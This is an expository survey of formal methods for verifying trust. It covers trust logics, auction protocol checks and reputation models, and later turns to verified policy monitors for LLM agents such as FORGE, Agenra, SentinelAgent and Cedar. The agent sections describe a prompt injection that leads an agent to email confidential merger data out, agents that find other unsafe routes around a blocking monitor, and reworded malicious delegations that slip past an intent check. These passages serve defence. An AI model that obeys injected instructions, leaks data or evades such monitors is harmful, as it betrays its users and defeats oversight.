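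The secret is detectable in every test except the second. In that test, Bob is a member and the job runs with the conditional permission, but his membership counts as opaque because a different policy would have given the same answers. In that policy, Bob becomes a member only when the authority states that Eve is a member and owns the job. Koleini considers such a rule rather unlikely, so Eve can be almost sure of the secret. No such alternative exists in the registration attack, because both of Eve's credentials there are conditional and would have no effect if Bob were not registered.

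An attacker therefore can't be certain of an opaque secret but may still be able to make a very good guess. Unlike the newer program, the older one can list the alternative policies so that the analyst can judge whether any of them is plausible. Both programs also need a finite list of the credentials the attacker might hold. If the analyst leaves one out, the programs may classify a secret as opaque even though an attacker with that credential could detect it.

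## Checking whether one agent's trust in another is justified

At the conference, Dan is allowed to see who reviews Alice's paper, and no rule stops him from telling her, so the chair has to trust him not to. This trust is an expectation about his conduct, not a delegation. Policy analysis usually takes such expectations as given, for example when a restriction rule freezes the administrator's roles. Several research groups instead check the expectation itself by modelling how the agents can behave and testing whether the trust follows from the model.

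### What the trust operator means

Drawel and colleagues evaluate the formula T(i, j, φ), "agent i trusts agent j to bring about φ", on an interpreted system. They add a list to each agent's local state, with one value for every other agent. From a state s, another state s′ is accessible to i with regard to j if two conditions hold:

- The system can get from s to s′ through its ordinary steps.
- The value that i holds for j is the same in s and s′.

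T(i, j, φ) holds in s if φ holds in every accessible state other than s. The accessible states are the ones in which j behaves as i expects. Whoever builds the model determines these states by choosing the values, and the definition does not require the values to reflect any experience with j.

The definition resembles the one for knowledge, but trust depends on a single entry in agent i's local state rather than the whole state, and it concerns only what can still happen. If the entry never changes, every state the system can still reach is accessible, and trust is an ordinary safety property that excludes the current state. The trust operator differs from that property only when the entry's value varies, because it then leaves some of j's possible behaviour out of the check.

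Three further operators cover groups and chains of agents:

| Operator | States in which φ must hold |
|---|---|
| ET(G, j, φ), everyone's trust | those accessible to at least one member of the group G |
| DT(G, j, φ), distributed trust | those accessible to all members of G |
| PT(i, j, φ), propagated trust | those at the end of any chain of accessible states that leads from i, through other agents, to j |

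Everyone's trust means that each member of the group trusts j individually. Distributed trust is weaker, because it excludes any state that at least one member rules out.

### A purchase with four states

Suppose Alice and Dan have jointly ordered something from Bob and paid in advance. The last two columns contain the values the analyst chose.

| State | What has happened | Next state | Alice's value for Bob | Dan's value for Bob |
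|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | Alice and Dan have paid | s1, s2 or s3 | 1 | 1 |
| s1 | Bob has delivered on time | s1 | 1 | 1 |
| s2 | Bob has delivered late | s2 | 1 | 0 |
| s3 | Bob has kept the money | s3 | 0 | 1 |

From s0, Alice's accessible states are s1 and s2, and Dan's are s1 and s3. This gives the following results in s0:

| Formula | States to check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| T(Alice, Bob, delivered) | s1, s2 | holds |
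| T(Dan, Bob, delivered) | s1, s3 | fails |
| ET({Alice, Dan}, Bob, delivered) | s1, s2, s3 | fails |
| DT({Alice, Dan}, Bob, delivered on time) | s1 | holds |

Neither Alice nor Dan alone trusts Bob to deliver on time. But Alice rules out theft and Dan rules out lateness, so when they combine what they know, only state s1 is left.

Alice's trust depends entirely on the 0 in the last row. If the analyst changes it to 1, her trust fails, although Bob can do the same things as before. The positive result therefore means only that Bob delivers if he behaves as Alice expects. A restriction rule also leaves out steps that a trusted principal could take, but it lists them explicitly, whereas here a reader has to find the assumption among the values in the local states.

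The example also shows some odd consequences of the definitions. In s3, after Bob has kept the money, T(Alice, Bob, delivered) holds because no other state is accessible, so there is nothing to check. Distributed trust can also hold vacuously. If Dan's value in s1 were 0, he and Alice would have no accessible state in common, and the pair would trust Bob to do anything, even to both deliver and not deliver.

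A further problem is that one of the laws Drawel and colleagues list for propagated trust fails under their own definitions. The law is that if Alice trusts Dan to bring it about that Dan trusts Bob to deliver, then Alice has propagated trust in Bob to deliver. The purchase is a counterexample. Suppose Alice's value for Dan is the same in all four states, so s1, s2 and s3 are accessible to her with regard to Dan. Dan trusts Bob in each of them, because there is nothing left to check, so the "if" part holds. But a chain leads from s0 to s3 through Alice's value for Dan, and stays in s3 through Dan's value for Bob. Propagated trust therefore requires delivery in s3, where Bob has kept the money, so the "then" part fails.

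Some of this results from fixing a paradox in TCTL, an earlier logic from the same group. TCTL also required φ to be false in the current state, on the view that trust is complete once its content holds. If Alice trusts Bob to deliver, he has delivered in every accessible state, so in those states she no longer trusts him to deliver. She therefore trusts Bob to bring it about that she does not trust him to deliver. Drawel and colleagues dropped the requirement in their newer logic, BT. They accept that agents in BT trust everyone to bring about whatever is always true, and consider this less important in practice.

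### Degrees of trust

Bentahar, Drawel and Sadiki (2022), in *Quantitative Group Trust*, repair several of these faults. In their logic, GTL, trust requires at least one accessible state, so it can no longer hold merely because there is nothing to check. A formula about propagated trust also names the chain of agents, and the corresponding law claims only that the degree of trust is above zero. (Whether trust should carry over from one agent to the next at all is a separate dispute.)

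The degree of trust is a fraction:

degree = (accessible states other than s in which φ holds) / (all accessible states other than s)

In s0, Alice's degree of trust that Bob will deliver on time is 1/2. Everyone's trust that he will deliver at all has degree 2/3. Degrees can also be combined. For example, if an agent trusts another to degree at least 0.9 for one result and at least 0.8 for a second, its degree of trust for both together is at least 0.7.

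These numbers are proportions of states, not probabilities. On-time and late delivery count equally, even if Bob is late only once in a hundred orders. The degree of trust also depends on how finely the analyst divides the states. If the model split s2 into "a day late" and "a week late", with the same value for Bob in both, Alice's trust in punctual delivery would drop from 1/2 to 1/3 without any change in Bob's habits. Bentahar and colleagues point out that agents may join a system only briefly, which leaves too little data for a statistical estimate. That is a good reason to want another method, but counting states still does not measure how likely Bob is to deliver.

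The fraction also doesn't show whether Bob is responsible for the result, since "delivered" would be just as true if a neighbour delivered the goods. Bentahar and colleagues acknowledge that GTL leaves out the trusted agent's ability to bring about the result, and plan to add it.

### Checking the formulas with existing tools

BT extends computation tree logic (CTL), the logic that contains AG and EF, so Drawel and colleagues translate its formulas into CTL and use an existing model checker, NuSMV. For each state s and each accessible state s′, their program inserts an extra state between the two. It labels the extra state with χ, to mark it as artificial, and with a symbol for the trust relation, such as α for Alice's trust in Bob. The trust formula then becomes:

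T(Alice, Bob, φ)  →  AX(α → AX φ)

AX means "in every next state". The translated formula means that whenever a next state has the label α, φ holds in every state immediately after it. In the purchase, the extra states with this label lead to s1 and s2, as they should. The ordinary temporal operators gain the condition "not χ", which makes them skip the extra states. A translation published in 2018 did not distinguish added transitions from real ones, so some false formulas became true.

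The translation at most triples the size of the model. If the model lists every state, checking takes time proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the length of the formula. If the model instead consists of separate agent programs that the tool has to combine, checking is PSPACE-complete, as it is for CTL. Deciding whether any model satisfies a given BT formula is EXPTIME-complete. Checking GTL formulas is also PSPACE-complete for combined agent programs, but Bentahar and colleagues report no running times for it.

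The table compares BT with an earlier graded logic for individual trust. *Computationally Grounded Quantitative Trust with Time* (Drawel, Bentahar and Qu, 2020) extends MCMAS, a model checker for multi-agent systems, to check the graded logic. In this logic, trust can depend on a condition. For example, one formula requires that a buyer never trusts a seller to degree 0.95 or more to deliver without payment.

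| Logic and test | Agents | Reachable states | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BT, purchase orders | 3 | 5 | 0.01 s |
| | 33 | 2.4 × 10⁸ | 0.4 s |
| | 66 | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ | 31 min |
| Graded trust, breast cancer diagnosis | 6 | 19 | 0.1 s |
| | 24 | 117,325 | 27 min |
| | 30 | 2.0 million | 16 h |

The graded tool timed out with more than 30 agents. Both tests used the same type of processor and amount of memory, so the slower times probably come from the different tool and from having to count accessible states.

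The largest BT model has exactly 5²² states, the number that 22 independent copies of the three-agent, five-state protocol would produce. The first three models in the graded test likewise have 19, 19² and 19³ states. Adding copies of a small protocol is a fair test of memory use, but it gives little evidence about systems in which many agents' trust depends on one another.

One formula in the BT test is also easy to satisfy, because it requires only one reachable state in which every member of a group trusts the seller to make delivery possible. In the purchase example, the formula would be true even if Bob's only option were to keep the money, because there is nothing to check in s3 and so everyone trusts him there. It would be more informative to require this trust in every state where the buyers still have a choice.

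### Whether the other agent is able, and whether it is willing

*Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems*, by Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik, uses real probabilities and models the other agent's motives. In their logic, PRTL*, each agent has goals and a current intention, which determines how likely it is to choose each action. Other agents see only its actions. They estimate its goals and intention with preference functions, which are probabilities based on experience and on social or economic preferences, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule as they observe more. Trust is a probabilistic belief that another agent is able to do something (competence) or willing to do it (disposition), and a formula can require this belief to reach a given probability.

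Their running example is a game in which Alice has 10 dollars and Bob has 5. If she invests her money with him, he turns the 15 dollars into 40. He then either shares, so that each gets 20, or keeps everything. Alice may be active, in which case she invests with probability 0.9, or passive, in which case she invests with probability 0.3. Bob initially believes that she is active with probability 2/3. After she invests, his belief rises:

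(2/3 × 0.9) / (2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.3) = 6/7

Bob may be an investor, who wants a good long-term relationship with Alice, or an opportunist. Alice considers both equally likely, and thinks that an investor would share with probability 3/4 and an opportunist never would. She therefore believes he will share with probability 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8. Whatever his goals are, Bob is able to share, so her doubts are about his disposition and not his competence. If she cares only about money, she should not invest, because her expected return is 3/8 × 20 = 7.50 dollars and she already has 10.

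Alice is too pessimistic about investors. In the model, Bob always shares if he is an investor and she has invested, because her investment convinces him that she is active. A PRTL* formula about her trust still uses her estimate of 3/4. Huang and colleagues chose this deliberately to capture human trust, including misplaced trust. They mention a fatal crash of a Tesla on autopilot, which they attribute to the driver's excessive reliance on the system. Checking whether Alice trusts Bob therefore does not show whether her trust is justified. To determine that, an analyst would have to compare her beliefs with Bob's actual strategy.

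No algorithm can check every PRTL* formula on every system. Strategies and beliefs may depend on the entire history, so even a system with a few states can produce infinitely many histories and belief distributions. The investment game avoids this difficulty because it ends after a few moves. Huang and colleagues identify restrictions on the logic and on the system that make the problem decidable, and in some cases tractable.

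### Checking an interaction before joining it

An agent in an open system may have to decide within seconds whether to deal with strangers. *Dynamic Verification of Trust in Distributed Open Systems* (Osman and Robertson, 2007) proposes that the agent run a model checker first. *Runtime Verification of Deontic and Trust Models in Multiagent Interactions* (Osman, 2008) describes the method in detail. The model checker, MCID, takes as input the protocol of the interaction, the agent's own trust rules, and any constraints that the other participants have published, for example that a buyer can pay only by PayPal. It doesn't need access to the other agents' programs.

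Some trust rules concern a particular agent. In Osman's auction example, a bidder trusts an auctioneer only if the auctioneer has more than 50 ratings, more than 70% of all ratings are positive, and more than 90% of the latest 20 are positive. If the auctioneer doesn't meet these conditions, MCID accepts the interaction only if the auctioneer does nothing in it. A rule can also concern a single action, such as delivering DVDs, in which case only that action must be absent.

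Other rules concern the protocol. An auctioneer may want a protocol that gives bidders no reason to lie about what an item is worth to them. Suppose the item is worth 10 to Alice and she has one rival. Osman's rule covers six cases, shown here for two kinds of sealed-bid auction. The highest bidder wins in both, but pays the second-highest bid in one and their own bid in the other.

| Rival's bid | Alice's bid | Second-price auction | First-price auction |
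|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10 (truthful) | wins, pays 7 | wins, pays 10 |
| 7 | 8 | wins, pays 7 | wins, pays 8 |
| 7 | 6 | loses | loses |
| 12 | 10 (truthful) | loses | loses |
| 12 | 11 | loses | loses |
| 12 | 13 | wins, pays 12 | wins, pays 13 |

In the second-price auction no lie helps Alice. In the first-price auction, she saves 2 by bidding 8, so the protocol fails the check.

Osman's main version of the rule requires the price after an excessive bid to be at least the price after a truthful winning bid, which is 7 here. A protocol that sold the item to an overbidder for 8 would pass, although Alice would gain 2 by overbidding. Osman's stricter version compares the price with the item's true value to the bidder, and would catch this fault.

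With one auctioneer and two bidders, MCID checked each of five rules in 0.01 to 0.2 seconds, which is fast enough for an agent to run the checks before joining the auction. Osman argues that the results also hold for more bidders, since only the highest rival bid affects Alice. For other protocols, the designer has to state how many agents a check must include. Osman concedes that finding this number is not always trivial and may require an additional proof.

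The check tests only whether the protocol rewards lying, since Osman considers it impossible to predict what anyone will bid. Checking the agents' own programs would give stronger results, but Osman objects that agents in open systems will not reveal them, since no bidder wants to publish its bidding strategy. This defence is convincing, but leaving the programs unchecked limits what a positive result shows. The bidder learns that the auctioneer's ratings meet the bidder's standard and that the protocol is sound, but the auctioneer may still fail to deliver.

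### Tying trust to ability and commitment

Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah (2023) argue in *Trust Modelling and Verification Using Event-B* that a user should trust a delivery vehicle with a task only if it can do the task now. They object to relying on an agent's record, because a vehicle that has completed every previous job may still be unable to take the next one if its battery is low. They build this requirement into an Event-B model.

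Event-B is a method for developing a system in stages. The first model is simple, each refinement adds detail, and a theorem prover checks that each stage is consistent with the one before. The trust model has three stages, and each adds a condition that must hold before agent i can trust a group of agents j with task t:

1. The group j is able to deliver t.
2. Agent i knows the abilities of j.
3. The group j has publicly committed to deliver t for i.

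The third condition is necessary because a fully charged vehicle nearby may already be working for someone else. Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah use public commitments in place of intentions because they consider full access to an agent's intentions incompatible with privacy and good software design. *Model checking combined trust and commitments in Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) similarly combines trust and commitments in a branching-time logic, whose formulas can express properties of both at once. Model checking for this logic remains in the same complexity classes as for BT.

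If all the conditions hold, an event called `trust` adds the triple (i, j, t) to a table of trust relationships. Rodin, the tool for Event-B, automatically proved that this event preserves two invariants. One is that no agent trusts itself with a task. The other is that, for every user and task, the user trusts some group that meets all three conditions.

This result is modest, because an event that only adds trust can hardly leave a task without a trusted group. The method would be more useful in the difficult cases, where an agent loses an ability or withdraws a commitment, but the short paper presents only part of a simplified model and includes no such event. Another invariant limits the trust table to tasks that the trusted group can deliver. If a developer added an event in which a vehicle loses an ability because its battery runs low, the proof of this invariant would fail until the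 event also removed the trust that depended on that ability. If no other vehicle could do the job, the proof that every task has a trusted group would fail too.

However, the model relies on a table of which group can deliver which task, rather than calculating these abilities, and the proof assumes the table is correct. Whoever fills in the table must judge, for example, whether a half-charged battery is enough to carry five kilograms of groceries across town. Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah describe their work as an initial step and report no results from model checking.

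### Letting trust respond to behaviour

An analyst can avoid assuming that the other agent is honest by modelling both honest and dishonest behaviour, together with the way trust changes in response. Aldini, in *Modeling and Verification of Trust and Reputation Systems*, takes this approach. In the example, a customer requests services from three providers and may or may not pay for each one. Providers hold a trust value for the customer between 0 and 10, and serve the customer only if the combined value reaches their minimum:

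combined trust = ρ × own experience + (1 − ρ) × average recommendation from others

| | Starting trust and minimum | ρ | After payment | After non-payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider 1 | 2 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| Provider 2 | 3 | 0.8 | +1 | −1 |
| Provider 3 | 5 | 0.8 | +1 | −10 |

With these settings, a dishonest customer can keep getting service from provider 1 without ever paying. Suppose the customer pays provider 2 three times, which raises provider 2's trust in the customer to 6, has no dealings with provider 3, and never pays provider 1. Provider 1's own experience soon falls to 0, but its combined trust is still 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 6 = 3, above its minimum of 2. Provider 3 would refuse the customer after one unpaid service, because its own experience would drop to 0 and even a perfect recommendation would raise its combined trust only to 2.

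Aldini uses model checking to find out how such settings affect the system. The result shows how much a provider can lose if its trust is misplaced. It still depends on the model's assumptions, such as whether providers give honest recommendations, but not on the customer's good intentions.

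## Enforcing a verified policy on AI agents

Aldini's customer can only pay or not pay after each service, so an analyst can model both options. An agent driven by a large language model (LLM) has no such list of options. It chooses each step while it runs, based on text that mixes the user's instructions with retrieved documents and the results of earlier steps. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) contrasts this with ordinary distributed software, where the code fixes which component calls which. Nobody can write down an LLM agent's behaviour as a protocol, and an attacker can even change that behaviour by hiding instructions in a document the agent reads (prompt injection).

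An LLM only produces text. To send an e-mail or delete a file, it relies on other software to call a tool, and that software can block the call. Developers therefore place a reference monitor between the agent and its tools, and prove properties of the monitor. The proofs treat the agent as a black box that may request anything, so they do not depend on why it makes a request.

The Amazon Web Services (AWS) article *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes the drawbacks of two alternatives. A fixed workflow removes the flexibility that made an LLM attractive. Asking a person to approve each important step takes away the agent's autonomy, and people tire of approving.

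A proof about a monitor relies on assumptions about the software around it. Every relevant action has to pass through the monitor, a requirement known as complete mediation. A translation layer has to turn tool calls into accurate facts and the user's wishes into rules that match them. The identities in those facts also have to be authentic, or the monitor could apply Alice's permissions to a request from Eve.

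### Delegation chains and attenuation

An agent often delegates part of its task to another agent. A delegation chain is the sequence of delegations from a person to the agent that finally acts. In *SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026), each delegation is a signed token that records who delegates to whom, the scope (the set of permitted actions), an expiry time, and a hash (a fingerprint) of the previous token. In a well-formed chain, the first delegator is a person, each later delegator is the recipient of the previous delegation, and each hash matches the previous token.

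Attenuation requires every scope to be a subset of the previous one:

σᵢ₊₁ ⊆ σᵢ for every step i

Patil's example is an application for disability benefits. An intake agent is allowed to read records and query eligibility. It delegates only permission to read records to a second agent, which therefore cannot query eligibility or authorise another agent to do so. By induction, no agent further down the chain can gain a permission that the first agent did not have.

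To apply this rule, a program has to determine which of two scopes is narrower. That is easy for lists of actions, but Ibrahim and Li point out that the general answer depends on the domain, and they leave it to the policy's designer.

Attenuation also does not limit totals. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who lets an agent buy one item. The agent delegates to two purchasing agents, each with a limit of one. Neither limit exceeds the original, but together the two agents can buy two items. To prevent this, the agents need a shared count, which the system has to check and update in one step, as with Peng and Wu's spending limit. Retries make it harder to keep the count accurate. If a purchase times out, ordinary software repeats the request under the same identifier, so the shop can recognise the duplicate. An LLM agent may instead change the order or switch to another tool, and the shop then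 treats the retry as a new purchase.

### Blocking an e-mail with Datalog rules

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* presents FORGE, a monitor that evaluates a Datalog policy before each action. FORGE records every message, tool call and tool result as an event, and notes which earlier events may have influenced it. One of its policies blocks outgoing messages that depend on both untrusted and confidential material:

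```
tainted(E)   :- untrustedInput(E).
tainted(E)   :- dependsOn(E, F), tainted(F).
hasSecret(E) :- sensitiveInput(E).
hasSecret(E) :- dependsOn(E, F), hasSecret(F).
deny(A)      :- externalSend(A), tainted(A), hasSecret(A).
```

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a supplier's document, and the document contains a hidden instruction to send internal data to an outside address. If the agent obeys, FORGE records these events:

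| Event | What happens | Facts for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| v0 | A system message configures the agent | |
| v1 | The user asks for the summary | |
| v2 | The agent requests the supplier's document | |
| v3 | The file system returns it | `untrustedInput(v3)` |
| v4 | The agent requests an internal file | |
| v5 | The file system returns confidential data | `sensitiveInput(v5)` |
| v6 | The agent tries to e-mail an outside address | `externalSend(v6)`, `dependsOn(v6, v3)`, `dependsOn(v6, v5)` |

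FORGE then decides on v6 as follows:

1. It holds the e-mail back and waits until the policy engine has received every event that v6 depends on. It also adds facts about the requester's identity, which it obtains by validating credentials.
2. The first rule derives `tainted(v3)` from `untrustedInput(v3)`. The second derives `tainted(v6)`, because v6 depends on v3.
3. The next two rules derive `hasSecret(v5)` and then `hasSecret(v6)` in the same way.
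4. The last rule derives `deny(v6)`. FORGE blocks the e-mail and returns the reason to the agent.

If the agent had read only the supplier's document, the e-mail would have gone out, because the policy could not derive `hasSecret(v6)`.

FORGE guarantees that an action never runs if the policy derives a denial for it. This requires complete mediation and what the paper calls faithful observation, meaning that the recorded facts match the real events, dependencies and identities. A dependency missing from the record can let a secret out, because this policy permits any action for which it derives no denial. An unnecessary dependency can only cause the policy to block too much. In RT, by contrast, a missing credential can only lead to a refusal. FORGE also supports policies that refuse by default and need a rule to allow each action.

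The tests compared agents with and without the monitor:

| Test | Without FORGE | With FORGE |
|---|---|---|
| Thefts of top-secret data in 5 attacks | 5 | 0 |
| Unauthorised accesses to US drug-regulator data in 15 trials | 40 | 0 |
| Successful attacks on AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| AgentDojo tasks completed when there was no attack | 83.7% | 62.5% |
| Airline customer-service tasks completed | 74.7% | 81.5% |
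| Retail customer-service tasks completed | 86.3% | 87.4% |

In the theft test, the agent's prompt prohibited leaking data, but the agent acted on an injected message about a mandatory compliance audit and sent out merger plans. The agent ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, so five failures out of five are weak evidence of how often a current model would fail. FORGE's protection does not depend on the model detecting the attack.

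The effect of enforcement on useful work varies. On AgentDojo, the agents completed about a quarter fewer harmless tasks. A likely reason is that FORGE treats each LLM output as dependent on every message the model received, including irrelevant ones. In customer service the monitor helped, perhaps because its explanations of refusals let the agent correct its mistakes. But *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey, reports a study of similar tasks in which 94% of unsafe actions were blocked, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The agents found other unsafe routes. The survey calls for independent replication of this single study.

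The decisions are fast, with a median time below one millisecond in the customer-service tests, but whole runs can slow down much more. In the theft test, runs took 7.6 to 11.1 seconds instead of 5.3, partly because a blocked agent calls its model again.

### Permissions that run out

Some permissions allow an action only a limited number of times. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) shows that extending such a permission can stop a legitimate task from finishing. Its monitor keeps an ordered list of permissions, each with a quota. It counts each request against the first permission that covers it and has quota left. It does this before the tool runs and does not restore the quota if the tool fails.

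Suppose a task may delete files A and B once each. The first permission allows one deletion of B, and the second allows one deletion of A. An administrator then extends the first permission to cover either file:

| Requests | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Delete B, then A | both succeed | both succeed |
| Delete A, then B | both succeed | the second fails |
| Delete A, then A again | the second fails | both succeed |

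After the change, deleting A uses up the first permission. The second does not cover B, so the monitor refuses the next request, which is to delete B. The change breaks a legitimate workflow and also lets A be deleted twice. A test that only deleted B and then A would miss both problems.

A better rule for choosing which permission to use up cannot always help. Suppose one permission covers A or B, another covers A or C, and the first request is for A. The monitor has to choose a permission before it knows which request will come later. If it uses up the first, a later request for B fails, and if it uses up the second, a later request for C fails.

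Shivakumar and colleagues therefore check each change to the policy with a simulation argument. Let u be the usage counters under the old policy and u′ those under the new one. The argument needs a relation R between the two with these properties:

- R(u, u′) holds at the start, when nobody has used anything.
- Whenever R(u, u′) holds and the old policy accepts a request, the new policy accepts it too, and R holds again for the updated counters.

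By induction, the new policy then accepts every sequence of requests that the old one accepted, however long.

For an increased quota, R can be "every permission has at least as much quota left under the new policy". Suppose the old policy charges a certain permission for a request. That permission also has quota left under the new policy, so the new policy charges either that permission or an earlier one in the list. If both policies charge the same permission, its quota falls by the same amount under each, and R still holds. If the new policy charges an earlier permission, the old policy must already have exhausted it, so the new policy cannot have less of it left, and R still holds.

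No such relation exists for the change to the deletion permissions, because after A is deleted, the old policy can still accept a deletion of B and the new one cannot.

Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs, verifies these arguments. A Python program generates a candidate relation, and Lean checks it with the same matching function that the running monitor uses, so an incorrect relation cannot be certified. The proof covers the whole monitor, including failed calls, approvals, addresses that the agent discovers during the task, and any text that an e-mail might contain. It assumes that calls run one at a time and that tools return the same results under both policies. It does not cover the Python code that translates policies and passes calls to Lean.

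In a test with 51 policy changes, the method certified all 21 that preserved every workflow and none of the 30 that did not. Shivakumar and colleagues wrote these changes themselves and do not regard them as a representative sample. The method also certified a real change that raised the free-message quota from five to ten in Dyad, an open-source app builder. However, the model leaves out Dyad's refunds for failed messages and its quota resets over time.

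A policy change can preserve every existing workflow and still be unsafe. In another example, an agent has to e-mail the public part of a private report to Alice, with a quota of one e-mail. The monitor checks that the text came from the tool that removes private fields and that the address matches hers in a designated directory. Raising the quota to two preserves every old workflow but also lets the monitor approve a second e-mail. Agenra searches separately for forbidden sequences, but only up to a chosen number of steps.

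### Tracing an agent's permission to a person

The main theorem about Ibrahim and Li's relationship graph concerns an agent a that has permission r on an object o. In that case there is a person u for whom all of these conditions hold:

- u has permission r on o under the organisation's original rules.
- A chain of currently valid delegations leads from u to a.
- a has an active session in a scope that covers o.

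A session is a running instance of an agent. A scope here is a part of the organisation, such as a department or a project, not a set of actions as in Patil's tokens.

In their example, Alice may view a project folder in the web department. She delegates to a planning agent until midnight, and the planner delegates to a document reader with a session in that department. The document reader can now view the folder. It loses access if Alice loses hers, if either delegation ends or if the session closes, unless another person also meets all three conditions.

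The proof follows from the rules that Ibrahim and Li add for agents. Agents are a new type that the original rules never mention, so an agent can gain a permission only through the added rules. These rules grant a permission to an agent only if it has a suitable session and a delegation chain connects it to a person with that permission. The added rules cannot change anyone's existing access, because they grant permissions only to agents.

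The theorem does not require Alice to have delegated this particular permission. The basic rules use the same delegation relation for viewing and editing, so if Alice may also edit the folder, the reader could qualify as an editor. Ibrahim and Li describe a reader whose delegation covers only reading, so that a malicious document cannot cause it to change code. To get this protection, the policy's author has to add a suitable condition to the delegation or separate the scopes.

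The theorem also relies on six conditions about the original rules and how the new ones connect to them. For example, a delegation chain may start only from people who already have the permission. The median check took under 7 milliseconds with about 786,000 stored relationships.

### Authority inside the proof, intent outside it

Patil's SentinelAgent applies attenuation and six other requirements to each delegation chain. A central service issues every token, and agents cannot sign their own.

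| Property | Requirement | In the formal check? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowing authority | No agent passes on more than it received | yes |
| Preserved policy | Rules attached to the first delegation apply to all later ones | yes |
| Traceability | An auditor can reconstruct the chain behind any action | yes |
| Containment | After the service detects a violation, further damage has a limit | yes |
| Permitted calls | An agent makes only the calls that its scope lists | yes |
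| Permitted outputs | An agent returns only the listed types of output | yes |
| Preserved intent | Each subtask serves the person's original purpose | no |

Patil described the first six in TLA+, a language for specifying transition systems, and ran its model checker on two configurations. The checker explored 368,509 states in one and 2,744,789 in the other, and found no violation. As with any search of a finite model, the result covers only the configurations checked. It also applies only to the design, not to the roughly 350 lines of Python that implement it. A mistake in the code that compares scopes could break attenuation even if the model is correct.

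The containment property is weaker than its name suggests because it sets no limit for low-risk tools, and auditors find any damage afterwards. For high-risk tools, the service authorises each call, so it can stop the next one immediately.

The formal check does not cover intent, because intent depends on the meaning of ordinary language. In one of Patil's examples, a request to compile veterans' outreach data for partner organisations could be meant to support the community or to prepare to sell the data to insurers. SentinelAgent therefore estimates intent with a keyword filter and a language model that checks for contradictions between the subtask and the original request.

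The language model detected 1.7% of malicious delegations before training and 88.3% after training on 190 examples. But when attackers carefully reworded their requests, the intent check caught only 3 of 23 (13%).

The full system still stopped all 150 attacks in Patil's benchmark and blocked none of the 366 harmless scenarios, mainly because it also checks calls and outputs. This is weaker evidence than it looks because Patil designed both the benchmark and the defence, and built each category of attack so that at least one check could catch it. Patil acknowledges that an attack would succeed if it sounded harmless, used a permitted call and returned a permitted type of output. The formal properties limit what such an attacker can do but do not prevent the misuse of valid authority.

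### Cedar and the limits of checking one request

Cedar is an open-source policy language from Amazon. It denies every request that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a request overrides any that permit it. Hicks describes in *Cedar* how the language's developers modelled the decision program in Dafny, a verification language, and proved security properties of the model. They then ran millions of automated tests to check that the real program, written in Rust, gives the same answers as the model. Cedar therefore relies on testing to connect the proofs to the real program, whereas Agenra runs functions that its proofs directly cover.

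*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) notes that Amazon's analysis tools for the Cedar policy language, announced in June 2025, include a compiler verified in Lean. The tools translate policies into logical formulas that a program can analyse for all possible requests.

Companies can use Cedar to control agents through AgentCore, Amazon's platform for running them. A gateway intercepts each tool call and checks it against the policy. This feature became generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The gateway also hides from the agent any tools that the policy would never allow it to use.

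The analysis is most useful when someone edits a policy. In one of AWS's examples, a rule permits a bulk discount on orders of at least 50 items, except for limited editions. An administrator changes the exception to "limited editions in orders of more than 200". The exception now covers fewer orders, so the rule permits more, even though the added condition looks stricter. For example, an order of 73 limited-edition items now qualifies for the discount, which it did not under the old policy. The analysis reports that the new policy is more permissive for discounts and unchanged for refunds.

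Administrators can also describe a rule in ordinary language and have an LLM translate it into Cedar. The system checks that the result refers to real tools and arguments, then looks for errors such as a rule that permits everything or can never apply. These checks cannot detect a plausible rule that differs from what the administrator meant.

Cedar handles some identity information separately from the agent's output. For example, a discount rule may require a platinum customer and an order of at least 50 items. The LLM cannot alter the customer's status, which comes from an identity token, but it supplies the quantity, so the policy has to limit that value.

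Cedar evaluates standard policies against only the current request, so they cannot express many rules that developers want. *FAVA* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined projects' instruction files for coding agents and found that 90% of the projects had rules about the order of actions, such as running tests before saving a change to the code.

In August 2026 Amazon added temporal policies, written in an extension of Cedar called Dogwood. AWS's *Temporal policies* gives the example of a policy that permits a sale of shares only if an approval for the same stock and number of shares came within the previous hour. But Cedar's analysis tools do not support temporal conditions, so companies lose automatic analysis for any policy that contains them. InfoQ (2026) reports that Amazon created a separate language because of this limitation.

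*LEANGUARD* (2026) offers a different guarantee for rules about sequences. It proves in Lean that its monitor's output matches the rule's meaning in temporal logic for every possible history. The proof shows that the monitor applies the rules correctly, but not that they are the right rules.

Temporal policies also depend on where the history begins. In Amazon's system, the caller chooses the session identifier and each new session starts with an empty history, so a limit of three sales per session does not stop a caller who keeps opening new sessions. When an administrator adds or updates a temporal policy, Amazon ends all active sessions affected by the change. This interrupts work, but it closes the kind of loophole that Pucella and Weissman found in the university's rules, where a student completed one stage under the old policy and the next under the new one.

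### What each proof assumes

The systems prove different things, but all of them depend on mediation, translation and identity:

| System | What the proof or analysis covers | Mediation | Translation | Identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORGE | An action with a derived denial never runs | Every relevant action passes through the monitor | The policy matches the user's wishes, and the event record is complete | The credentials belong to the requester |
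| Agenra | Certified changes preserve workflows | Tools run only through the monitor, one call at a time | The Python layer is correct, and tools have only their declared effects | The application has authenticated the user |
| Ibrahim and Li's graph | Every agent permission traces to a person | Enforcement points intercept every access | The original rules and their connection to the new ones meet the six conditions | Only verified delegations enter the graph |
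| SentinelAgent | Six properties hold in the checked models | Every call passes through the central service | The code matches the model, and the lists of permitted calls are right | The signing keys and the register of agents are secure |
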